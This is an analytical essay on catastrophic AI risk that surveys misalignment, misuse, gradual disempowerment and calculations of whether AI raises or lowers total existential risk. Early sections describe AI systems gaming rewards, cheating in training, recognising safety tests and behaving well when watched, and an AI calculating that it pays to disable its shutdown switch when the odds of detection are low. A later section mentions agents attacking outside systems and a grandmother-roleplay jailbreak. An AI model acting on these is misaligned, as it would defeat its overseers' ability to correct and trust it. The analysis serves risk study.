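An AI system that pursued aims of its own would be a new kind of agent, unlike a car, which never chooses its own destination. AI might also do harm on a new scale, just as hydrogen bombs could destroy a civilisation in an afternoon and gunpowder could not. People's ability to correct a mistake matters most. A company can withdraw a harmful drug, but nobody could withdraw a pathogen that had spread around the world, or an AI system that had learned to prevent its own shutdown.

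*A*, the harm AI adds, includes both new and old kinds of harm. Whether a danger is new still matters, because the optimists' best evidence is the record of earlier technologies, which is a poor guide to dangers those technologies did not pose.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort the dangers by cause:

| Source of risk | What goes wrong | Older parallel |
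|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People use AI to cause mass harm on purpose | The cult Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 |
| AI race | Rivals deploy unsafe systems for fear of falling behind | The nuclear arms race |
| Organisational failure | A careless company or a complex system causes an accident | Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle |
| Rogue AI | People lose control of a system more intelligent than they are | Nothing close |

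### Aims that nobody chose

Developers train modern AI rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software. They choose examples and a way of scoring the system's behaviour, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the scores are good. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares this to growing something rather than building it. Because nobody writes the system's aims into it, they may differ from what the developer intended.

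Sometimes the score a system is trained to maximize is a poor measure of what its developer wants. In 2016 Amodei and Jack Clark, then both at OpenAI, described a system trained to play a boat-racing game. Players earn points for hitting targets, so the system drove in circles, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire and never finished the race, but the system scored about 20% more than human players. Hendrycks and colleagues call this proxy gaming.

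An AI system can score well in training without having learned the aim its designers intended. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a system on a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the right-hand end. Its behaviour in training would have looked the same whether it had learned to reach the coin or to run to the end of the level.

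Neither of these systems was dangerous. The fear of more capable systems comes from a further argument, that systems with very different aims would benefit from the same intermediate steps. Suppose a system scores 100 points for finishing a month-long task, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off first. It can expect 90 points if it leaves the switch alone, and 98 if it gives up 2 points to disable it. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or selling shoes, and similar calculations favour acquiring money, computers and allies.

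Developers can penalise such behaviour only when they notice it. If they catch the system with probability *d* and take away *L* points, disabling the switch still raises its expected score whenever *dL* is less than 8. A penalty of 50 points therefore does not deter it if the chance of detection is below 16%.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in 2021. Imagine that a machine can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leaves it a choice among three others. If someone assigns values to the four outcomes at random, there is a three-in-four chance that the best one requires staying on. Turner's group showed that in a broad class of decision problems, keeping options open in this way is better for most possible goals. But training does not pick goals at random, and Turner has warned against treating the theorem as a prediction about trained systems.

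Amodei similarly complains that pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof and quietly assume that an AI system will pursue a single narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers find instead that models absorb a wide range of human-like characters from the text they learn from, and that later training seems mostly to select among these characters. A commenter in the discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the single-minded machine is "a carefully argued conclusion", not a hidden assumption. Amodei has better evidence about the models of 2026, but the older argument for a single-minded machine becomes more relevant as developers increasingly train systems by trial and error on long tasks.

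Amodei has a separate worry that does not depend on that argument: training produces many strange behaviours, some of which will persist, and some of those will be destructive. A model might be influenced by the science fiction it has read about machines that rebel, or reason its way to an extreme moral view. Few people would have predicted either the problem or the solution in one Anthropic experiment. Researchers told a model not to cheat in its training exercises but left cheating possible. The model cheated, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and began to behave badly in other ways. The researchers fixed this by telling the model that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the exercises.

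Critics say that researchers provoke bad behaviour by building artificial traps. Amodei replies that real training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training exercises. He also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell when it was taking a safety test. This makes a clean result less reassuring. In the earlier example, a person lowered her estimate of the probability of dangerous misalignment from 20% to 7% after a clean result, because she thought tests were 80% likely to expose a misaligned system. If such a system can sometimes recognise tests and behave well, reducing that likelihood to 40%, a clean result lowers her estimate only from 20% to 18%.

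Amodei doubts that good AI systems would keep bad ones in check, as people do with each other, because companies train their systems by similar methods, so many might fail in the same way at once. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people may come to rely on AI for essential services and forget how to run them without it. People might still be able to switch the systems off, but doing so would be like switching off the internet.

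### Ability and motive

Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about the end of the world, and it had money and trained scientists. Its attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured thousands. The cult also tried to spread anthrax but killed no one because it lacked the skill.

Amodei thinks society usually avoids deliberate plagues because someone capable of making one probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while the disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers can't make one. An AI system that guided the loner through every step would give him the expert's ability.

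Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and they treat the risk as proportional to that number. If one in ten million capable people would release a plague in any given year, the annual chance of an attack is 0.3% with 30,000 such people, but 26% if AI raises their number to 3 million. The true figure could be higher, because the newcomers would include more people with a motive. It could also be much lower, because advice is no substitute for laboratory experience. In one of their examples, researchers reversed the scoring of a drug-design system so that it rewarded toxicity, and it produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours, though making any of them would still take practical skill.

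Amodei rejects the sceptics' old argument that everything a chatbot could tell a terrorist was already on Google. He says that genomes are freely available but a lot of the practical know-how is not, and that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. The company made these measurements itself, and tripling a very small chance can leave it very small. Amodei thinks the best objection is that a biological attack takes months, might infect the attacker and doesn't suit the fantasies of most violent people. He considers this weak protection, because terrorists have been patient before and the motive only has to arise once.

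Society can also make biological attacks harder in ways that don't involve AI. Amodei reports that in one study, 36 of 38 gene-synthesis companies filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Mandatory checks on such orders would hinder attackers whether or not they used a chatbot, so part of the apparent risk from AI comes from neglecting an older risk.

### When nobody needs people

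The dangers described so far all involve a hostile machine or person. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their future without either. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen it disappear.

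Shops sell to ordinary people because they have money, and they have it mostly because employers need their work. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century. If AI did the work more cheaply, that money would go to the owners of the machines. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't, so even managers who disliked the change would have a reason to go along with it. Young people would see little point in training for years for jobs that AI might soon take, and with fewer trained people to hire, employers would have more reason to use AI.

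Governments also depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials. This gave even autocrats a reason to educate their people, and in South Korea and Taiwan education helped make democracy possible. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed its streets with machines would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could meanwhile spend their growing wealth on lobbying and persuasion, weakening the laws that might have protected workers.

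In the milder outcome that Kulveit's group describes, people stay comfortable but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In the harsher one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. In one of the group's simplified models, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before machines can do everything. If that model is right, years of rising wages would not be evidence against the group's theory.

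There is some evidence for the political part. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries rich in oil tend to be less democratic, perhaps because their rulers do not depend on taxing citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so existing democratic institutions can survive when citizens lose economic leverage, at least in a country surrounded by other democracies.

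*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption is questionable, because chip factories and power stations need political stability, and tens of millions of unemployed people who can still vote might well elect a government that bans the machines. Kulveit's group expects companies to use their wealth against such movements, but rich industries have lost elections before. The scenario is most plausible if the losses come slowly and most people feel well off until late. Policy would then have to work mainly on how society uses AI, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) suggests, because there is no single system to repair.

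The more familiar structural danger is that power passes to a few people. Autocrats have always needed others to carry out their orders, and some soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. Amodei fears that autonomous drones would remove this check, and that AI could read everyone's messages to find disloyalty before it spreads. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but he also lists democratic governments and AI companies, including his own. Power could also concentrate through wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP, which would be some $600 billion today, and Elon Musk's already exceeded that in January 2026. Tyranny and oligarchy are very old, but AI could make possible a tyranny that needed almost nobody's cooperation and so might never fall.

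### Old dangers made worse

AI can also add to the danger people already face from other sources. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes AI as a potential "risk factor", a term from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor, such as a war between great powers, makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself.

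They describe several such paths. An AI arms race could raise tension between nuclear states and take money and attention from work on other dangers. Recommendation systems that reward outrage could spread false claims about vaccines, so that fewer people cooperate in the next pandemic. The same systems could also make it harder to agree on climate policy. Training AI has a more direct effect through the energy it uses. They cite an estimate of 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide for one language model, or about 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. That is a tiny share of the world's emissions, although the industry has since grown enormously. They expect AI to have little effect on the risks from asteroids and volcanoes.

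None of this requires superintelligence, which makes the argument harder to dismiss as science fiction. But it shows only that these paths to harm exist, not how likely or severe the harm is. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also say that AI could help people deal with existential risks and that they are not trying to work out the net effect. Their paper gives a reason for caution about the optimists' inequality, because *s*, the share of existing harm that AI removes, could be negative for some dangers, such as nuclear war, meaning that AI would make them worse.

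### Would the benefits justify the risks?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI's benefits could justify the risks if the risks were negligible, but that the chance of extinction is too high, and "extinction is forever". They reject the comparison with a new drug because a drug's side effects are confined to the people who take it. They say developers should go slowly until existential risk is negligible, and suggest a threshold of less than 0.001% per century.

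This is a very strict standard. A 0.001% chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 83,000 expected deaths, about half the number of people who die on an ordinary day. Suppose another year of work would cut the risk from 0.01% to 0.001%. That would prevent about 750,000 expected deaths among people alive now. Waiting is then right if the delay leads to 265,000 deaths, as in the earlier example about dementia, but wrong if AI would have prevented a tenth of all deaths that year, or 6 million. The standard makes much more sense if future people count too.

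Accelerationists who care about the distant future argue that each year of delay puts another galaxy out of humanity's reach. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that extinction would put every galaxy out of reach, so people who think on that scale should be the most patient.

But the reply works only if waiting is safe, and Hendrycks's group give a good reason to doubt that. They describe how Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis, talked its captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo, and they credit luck with humanity's survival so far. If survival depends on luck, the background risk is well above 0.001% per century. If AI could reduce that risk, delaying AI would leave people exposed to it for longer.

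### The case that the danger is mostly old

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues gave sceptics their most useful tool in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They were writing about open models, which anyone can download and modify, and they complained that researchers kept showing that such a model could help a criminal without asking what he could do already. Their framework has six steps. Here they are for phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money:

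1. Identify the threat. A gang uses an open model to write personal emails to hospital staff and steal their passwords.
2. Establish the existing risk. Gangs sent such emails long before chatbots, and they can also hire writers or use a closed model.
3. List the existing defences. Mail filters, browser warnings and a second login step stop many attacks, whoever wrote the email.
4. Look for evidence of extra risk. This requires a comparison between emails written with the model and without it.
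5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Filters can check the sender and the link, which a well-written message does not disguise.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example that criminals can't easily automate the rest of the fraud.

In 2024, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues compared phishing emails that AI had researched and written with emails by human experts and ordinary mass phishing emails. About 54% of recipients clicked on a link in the AI emails, the same share as for the experts' emails, while only 12% did so in the mass emails. AI's advantage over the experts was that it could target thousands of people at a time for almost no money. However, Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two Microsoft researchers, argued in 2012 that thieves already had more passwords than they could use, because too few people were willing to move the stolen money. If that is still true, better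 emails will increase theft by less than they increase clicks.

This analysis is much better than the observation that chatbots can write phishing emails, and it directs effort to where fraud can be stopped. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, but a bank can stop a suspicious transfer.

The framework has a weakness when the baseline keeps moving. Suppose that each of 20 successive models makes a crime 5% more common than the tools available just before it. A reviewer could reasonably dismiss each increase, yet together they would make the crime 2.65 times as common. Reviewers can correct for this by comparing each model with the tools available at a fixed date, such as the year before chatbots became popular, as well as with its latest rival. Small increases can also add up across different crimes. Phishing, cloned voices and fake documents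 may each look manageable, but they all take up the time of the same police and erode the same public trust.

It is also hard to apply to events that have never happened, since there is no existing rate of engineered pandemics to compare with. And because it starts with an attacker, it doesn't help with misalignment, where the agent itself is new, or with gradual disempowerment, where everyone may be acting legally.

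### Is AI a normal technology?

Kapoor and Narayanan extended this kind of scepticism to AI as a whole in "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025). They use "normal" to mean that people can and should keep control of AI, as they do of other tools. They forecast slow change because, after a method is invented and products are built with it, offices and hospitals still have to reorganise around those products, which is the slow part.

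They apply this to misalignment too. Companies will want to see an AI system do well at less important work before they let it run anything important. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally, or grabbed resources it didn't need, would fail long before it had any power. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and prefer policies that would help in many possible futures, such as stronger defences and better monitoring. But they do take inequality, concentrated power and damage to democracy seriously.

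The argument about trial periods holds as long as behaviour in the trial predicts behaviour afterwards. It is weaker if models can recognise when they are being tested, or if competition leads companies to shorten their trials. Slow adoption also does not protect against Kulveit's scenario, which begins with firms handing over tasks one at a time to systems that have proved reliable.

Scott Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster change, replied in 2025 with "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". They argued that adoption is already quicker than Narayanan and Kapoor believe, because doctors and lawyers use chatbots without waiting for their employers' permission. Narayanan and Kapoor then published a guide to their essay, explaining that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Later that year the two sides agreed in a joint article that AI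 would be a normal technology until someone builds an extremely capable general system, that such a system would not be normal if it arrived within a few years, and that alignment is unsolved. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when such a system would arrive.

### Wanting the benefits and fearing the danger

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen's manifesto in November 2023 with "My techno-optimism". He agrees that technology has been enormously good and that delaying it harms people. But he considers AI different from other inventions, because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake humans as the dominant species. He proposes d/acc, where the *d* stands for "defensive", among other things. He shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm, but wants society to focus on speeding up technologies that protect people without giving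 anyone power over them, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, software with mathematical proofs of its security, and tools for checking what is true.

The order of invention matters because AI that makes it easy to design a virus will do less harm if filters and vaccines are ready first. This is a real answer to misuse, and it would be worth doing even if AI proves less capable than expected. It is less convincing against a superintelligence, since nobody knows what a defence against one would look like. Buterin recognised this in a follow-up in January 2025, suggesting legal liability and, if that proved insufficient, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need fresh approval every week from several international bodies, and would stop working without it.

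Amodei has moved in the same direction. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he calls AI potentially the gravest national security threat in a century, but he says the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing it is "fundamentally untenable", because others would build it anyway. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the piece more for its remedies than for its warnings. The remedies include better training, methods for looking inside models, laws that make companies disclose risks, and filters against biological weapons, which in some models account for nearly 5% of running costs. Amodei doubts that voluntary action will last, because a company could save that money by dropping the filters.

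Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he wrote that the industry must slow down, because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He thinks that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, since studying the models of that time was like doing psychology on bacteria, but that researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

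Under Amodei's plan, companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei wants to slow down even though he still hopes AI will advance medicine and has a personal reason to worry about delay. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

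*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. It argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that the right choices could make it "very small". This is a fair criticism of treating the probability of doom as fixed, but it doesn't follow that people know which choices are right. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards handle most problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practice badly inadequate for superintelligence.

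Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the worst outcomes more likely, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown might therefore suit Anthropic very well. In his second essay, Amodei partly meets this objection by calling for legislation, with compulsory audits and speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, though he still wants Anthropic to stay near the front.

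## Calculations of whether AI raises or lowers total risk

The investor Reid Hoffman accepts that AI creates a new existential risk but doesn't think this is a reason to stop building it. On the podcast TechStuff (2025), he describes existential risk as "a portfolio" that already includes nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids. He says he can't guarantee that nobody will build a killer robot. But he expects AI to help people fight pandemics and spot dangerous asteroids in time to deal with them, so he thinks "our existential risk overall goes down".

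In the notation used earlier, Hoffman claims that *A* is real but smaller than *sB*, and only for existential risk. Whether he is right depends on the size of each risk, and he gives no figures. *The only defense against existential risk is AI*, an online summary of another of his interviews, reports that he admits AI might make biological weapons easier to build, but that he also thinks AI is the only real defence he can see against them.

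Reid Hoffman's rule of thumb is to compare a risk with that of driving to the airport, he says in an interview with Liedtke (2025), *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*. He doesn't worry much about risks at that level, but he wants people to put more effort into steering around a danger that might be existential. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is roughly 1 in 100. Many estimates of the existential risk from AI are well above that, and a car crash doesn't threaten the rest of humanity.

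### A risk met once and a risk met every century

Bostrom's distinction between background risk and transition risk makes it possible to do Hoffman's sum. Let *a* be the chance that the transition to advanced AI ends in existential catastrophe, *b* the chance of such a catastrophe from everything else in one century, and *r* the share of *b* that AI removes if the transition goes well. To survive, people must get through the transition and then through every later century, so the chances of surviving each of these multiply. Over *n* centuries, the total risk is

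without AI: 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ

with AI: 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − (1 − *r*)*b*)ⁿ

This assumes that AI arrives at the start, that the risks are independent, and that *b* would otherwise stay the same.

The most widely used inputs are Toby Ord's personal estimates of existential risk over the next hundred years, from his book *The Precipice* (2020). McAleese (2022) uses them in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* to work out whether people should want advanced AI sooner or later.

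| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the century |
|---|---|
| AI with the wrong aims | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All other natural risks, including asteroids | 1 in 10,000 |

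Assuming the risks other than AI are independent, they total 8.7% a century. If AI removes all of them, the total risk this century is 10% with AI and 8.7% without it, so AI makes the century slightly more dangerous. Over two centuries, the risk without AI rises to 16.6%, while the risk with AI stays at 10%. The two risks are equal after about 116 years.

But 10% is the wrong figure for someone deciding whether to build advanced AI. Risk Frontiers' *Ranking of Potential Causes of Human Extinction* explains how Ord reached it. He put the chance that people develop AI smarter than humans this century at about 50%, and the chance that they then survive and keep control of their future at 80%. Half of 20% is 10%. For a world that does build it, *a* is therefore 20%, and AI takes much longer to pay off:

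| Share of other risks that AI removes | Years to break even if *a* is 10% | Years to break even if *a* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 116 | 245 |
| Three quarters | 153 | 323 |
| Half | 226 | 479 |
| A quarter | 448 | 948 |
| A tenth | 1,111 | 2,353 |
| None | Never | Never |

AI that removed every other risk would lower total risk within one century only if the risk from the transition to AI were below 8.7%. If AI removed half of the other risks, the limit would be about 4.5%.

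On these numbers, Hoffman's argument is wrong for the present century but could be right over a longer period, so people who care about the distant future have reason to accept it. Someone who expects to live another 50 years faces a background risk of 4.4%, and taking a 20% risk to remove it would leave them in much more danger. Bostrom's case for haste on behalf of people alive now therefore has to depend mainly on the prospect that AI would lengthen their lives.

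People should also be wary of applying the formula over very long horizons. The transition risk appears once and the background risk appears *n* times, so AI that removes any of the background risk eventually lowers total risk, however dangerous it is. Even with a 99% chance of catastrophe, AI that removed all other risks would break even after about 5,100 years. This is a reason to build it only if the background risk would otherwise stay at 8.7% a century for five thousand years, with nobody finding another remedy.

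### What the portfolio contains

On Ord's figures, the four dangers that Hoffman names add up to a risk of about 3.5% a century, nearly all of it from engineered pandemics. If AI removed all four and nothing else, it would take about 620 years to offset a 20% transition risk. Ord puts the risk from asteroids at about 1 in 1,000,000 a century, so perfect protection against them would offset almost none of the risk from AI.

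There is good evidence that natural risks are small. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) quotes Ord's reasoning that humans have survived about 2,000 centuries, which would be extraordinarily lucky if nature had a 1% chance of wiping them out in each. The chance of surviving them all would be about 1 in 500 million. A weakness of this reasoning is that people can only look back on a history they survived, but the geological record also suggests that impacts large enough to end humanity are very rare.

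Nobody has a comparable record for engineered pandemics, which matter far more to the result. AI might also increase this risk by giving more people the ability to make a pathogen. Suppose AI halves every other background risk but doubles this one. The total background risk then rises from 8.7% to about 9.3% a century, which makes *r* negative. AI would then increase total risk over every horizon, even if the transition carried no risk.

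*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a more general version of this possibility. In one of its scenarios, AI makes the economy grow much faster but does nothing to reduce existential risk, and the yearly chance of extinction rises with consumption. In a milder variant, that chance eventually levels off. Hoffman's argument requires AI to reduce existential risk, specifically the largest risks rather than the most familiar ones.

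### How much the inputs can bear

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that the purpose of his estimates is to "show the right order of magnitude". He did not intend them for calculations as precise as these. If *a* and *b* are each wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, an AI that removes all other risks could take anywhere from 23 to about 3,100 years to break even. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore reach opposite conclusions while both accepting Ord's table as roughly right.

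*Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) combines guesses with predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus. It gives AI a similar relative importance to Ord's estimate, but gives synthetic biology and climate change about a third as much as Ord does. If the whole background risk were a third of Ord's figure, AI with a 20% transition risk would take about 760 years to break even instead of 245. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament gave much lower figures for AI as well.

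Ord reviewed his own estimates in a 2024 talk. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the world was no longer on the worst path for emissions and scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and with the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads due to expire. For pandemics, he weighed faster vaccine development against weak institutions and AI's potential help to attackers. For AI, he welcomed governments' new interest but was worried by the race between large companies. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones heavily and didn't think any risk had changed enough to alter them.

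His table is also an imperfect comparison of worlds with and without AI, because he estimated the other risks for the future he expected, in which advanced AI may well arrive partway through the century and raise or lower them. His figure for AI already assumes that people will work hard to make it safe. McAleese points out that the risk would be far higher without that work, and guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

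### When does waiting help?

The value of *a* therefore depends on when people build the system, and the practical choice is more often when to build AI than whether to build it. According to McAleese, another year of waiting lowers total risk if it reduces the transition risk by more than it increases the risk from everything else.

He guesses that each year of alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the aims their makers intend, would cut the risk from AI by about one percentage point. At that rate, reducing a 50% risk to almost nothing would take 50 years. Each year of delay would expose people to an extra 0.0001% risk from nature, or 0.003% with nuclear war and environmental damage included. That is about 300 times less than the yearly gain from research. If these were the only other dangers, people could wait centuries to build AI.

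But new technologies such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology bring transition risks of their own, which McAleese puts at about 8% this century. Superintelligence might help people handle these risks, so one argument for developing it quickly is that it should arrive before these technologies do. People would then face the danger from AI first and have its help with the other dangers, instead of facing those unaided and then AI as well.

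McAleese treats this as a serious argument because 8% is close to Ord's 10% for AI. But his own condition compares yearly changes in risk, and 8% a century is only about 0.08% a year, a twelfth of the reduction he expects from another year of safety research. The case for speed becomes strong only if that research is much less productive than he thinks, or if the other dangerous technologies are likely to arrive in the next few years. If a year of research reduced the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, the gain from waiting would nearly disappear.

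McAleese also says that a delay could backfire. If computer chips kept getting cheaper while the leading laboratories waited, many more groups could afford to build a superintelligence, including some too poor to employ a safety team. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy that Bostrom calls differential technological development. Slowing synthetic biology and AI together would give people more time to work on AI safety without leaving them exposed to new pathogens. But McAleese admits that governments may find it hard to cooperate as closely as this would require.

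In Clearer Thinking's *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?* (2023), Hoffman argues that continuing to build AI, rather than waiting, is the way to make it safer, because larger models are easier to align. He describes the evidence as "a little bit better than a hypothesis, a little bit worse than a proof". The interviewer gives the example of users who tricked a chatbot into giving them a napalm recipe by asking it to play their grandmother, and Hoffman expects such tricks to get harder as models grow.

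A model that understands instructions better is easier to direct, but it can also do more damage when it goes wrong. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside computer systems in July 2026 were far more capable than any chatbot of 2023. Hoffman has a stronger argument if he means that researchers learn more from advanced models than from primitive ones. Amodei agrees with that but sees it as a reason to slow down now. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI, treats the productivity of safety work as uncertain, which seems wise because much depends on it.

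### The best date to launch

Damon Binder turned the trade-off into an exact rule. Let *S*(*t*) be the chance that humanity survives until year *t* without superintelligence, and *p*(*t*) the chance that a launch in that year goes well. If a successful launch ends all other existential risk, the chance of a good future is *S*(*t*) × *p*(*t*). Waiting raises *p* through safety work and lowers *S* through the background hazard, *λ*, which is the yearly chance of catastrophe from other causes. The best date comes when

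*p*′(*t*) / *p*(*t*) = *λ*

where *p*′ is the rate at which *p* is rising. In other words, people should wait while the chance of a safe launch grows by a larger percentage each year than the background hazard. Suppose a launch has an 80% chance of going well, and another year of work would make it 82%. That is an improvement of 2.5%. Ord's figures imply a background hazard of about 0.09% a year, so waiting is clearly right.

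The answer depends heavily on how quickly safety improves. Here are the results for a transition risk that starts at 20% and falls by a steady proportion each year, with Ord's background risk:

| Yearly fall in transition risk | Best time to launch | Transition risk at launch | Total risk, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | After 31 years | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| 1% | After 87 years | 8.3% | 15.4% |
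| 0.1% | At once | 20% | 20% |

Delaying the launch of AI is very beneficial when safety work goes well. If safety work achieves almost nothing, people who intend to launch at some point might as well do so immediately. If the background hazard never falls below some fixed level, the rule always leads to an eventual launch, because humanity would otherwise be certain to die out.

Binder also found a problem with leaving the decision to whoever is first able to launch. A government that fears its own destruction in a nuclear war faces a higher hazard than humanity as a whole. If it puts that hazard at 1% a year, and safety improves by 10% a year, it should launch when the transition risk has fallen to 9%, whereas humanity should wait until it is 0.9%. A published safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% could make things worse, because it might persuade this government to launch when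 everyone would be safer if it waited.

The model leaves out deaths short of an existential catastrophe and how good or bad the future would be if humanity survives. Counting the people who die waiting for a cure would make the best date earlier.

### Can faster growth make people safer?

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even though it may raise the danger in a given year. They make this case in "Existential Risk and Growth", a 2024 working paper revised in January 2026.

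Faster progress can lower total risk partly because people spend less time at each dangerous stage of technology. For example, if there is a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year while people know how to make terrible weapons but not how to defend against them, the total risk over 100 years is about 18%. If progress is twice as fast and this period lasts 50 years, the total risk falls to about 9.5%.

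The other reason is that richer people tend to buy more safety, because an extra dollar is worth less to a rich society and the society has more to lose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore expect the danger to rise at first and then fall as technology advances, much as air pollution did in many industrial countries, with faster growth bringing the safer period sooner.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model with one by the economist Charles Jones. In both, inventors can work on ordinary technology or on safety, and societies put more weight on safety as they grow richer. In Jones's model, growth isn't harmful in itself, but there is a reason to favour safety over growth because the two compete for inventors. In Aschenbrenner's, a larger economy can be more dangerous each year, but faster growth may still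 be worthwhile because it means fewer dangerous years.

This argument works for background risk, which builds up with time, but not in the same way for transition risk, which comes from each new invention. If each invention has a fixed chance of destroying the world, the total risk is the same whether people make the inventions over 50 years or 100. But if haste makes each invention more dangerous, faster progress raises the total. Fears about superintelligence are mostly of this kind, because companies in a race have less time to test what they build.

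The safety spending also depends on good policy. A government that weighed everyone's interests would spend more on safety as its country grew richer, but a company racing its rivals might spend less. Faster growth in science and wealth generally is also different from faster progress in AI alone. The model gives some support to speeding up medicine and energy, but much less to AI companies going as fast as they can.

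### Whether AI would remove the other risks

McAleese thinks an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to end all other existential risks. But somebody has to decide what to do with that power. Two hostile states might still fight a nuclear war even if each had a superintelligence that did exactly what its government wanted.

The transition might also happen more than once. If a new generation of systems arrived every ten years and each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, AI would add a 9.6% risk of catastrophe per century. That is more than the entire background risk it could remove, so AI would never lower total risk. The long-run case therefore depends on first finding a way to make AI safe that keeps working as the systems change.

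Hoffman also treats AI as a single thing. The systems that search telescope images for asteroids or predict the shapes of proteins are AI, but nobody fears that they will take over the world. A general superintelligence should get credit only for removing dangers that would remain after the use of these narrower tools, treaties and public health measures. The faster vaccines and cleaner indoor air that Buterin recommends would work against both natural and engineered viruses, and neither requires a superintelligence, though Hoffman says AI is the only way he can think of to fight pandemics on a large scale. If such measures removed half the background risk, even a superintelligence that removed all the rest would need about 500 years to offset a 20% transition risk.

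The best reply is that people can't design a narrow tool against a danger they haven't thought of. Unforeseen dangers and Ord's category of other risks from human activity add up to about 5.3% a century, well over half the background total, and people would want general intelligence if one of them appeared. Suppose narrower measures dealt with all the other risks, and superintelligence removed this 5.3%. Removing it would still take about 410 years to make up for a 20% risk from the transition to superintelligence, but only 95 years if safety work had first cut that risk to 5%.

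## Models that weigh longer lives and growth against extinction

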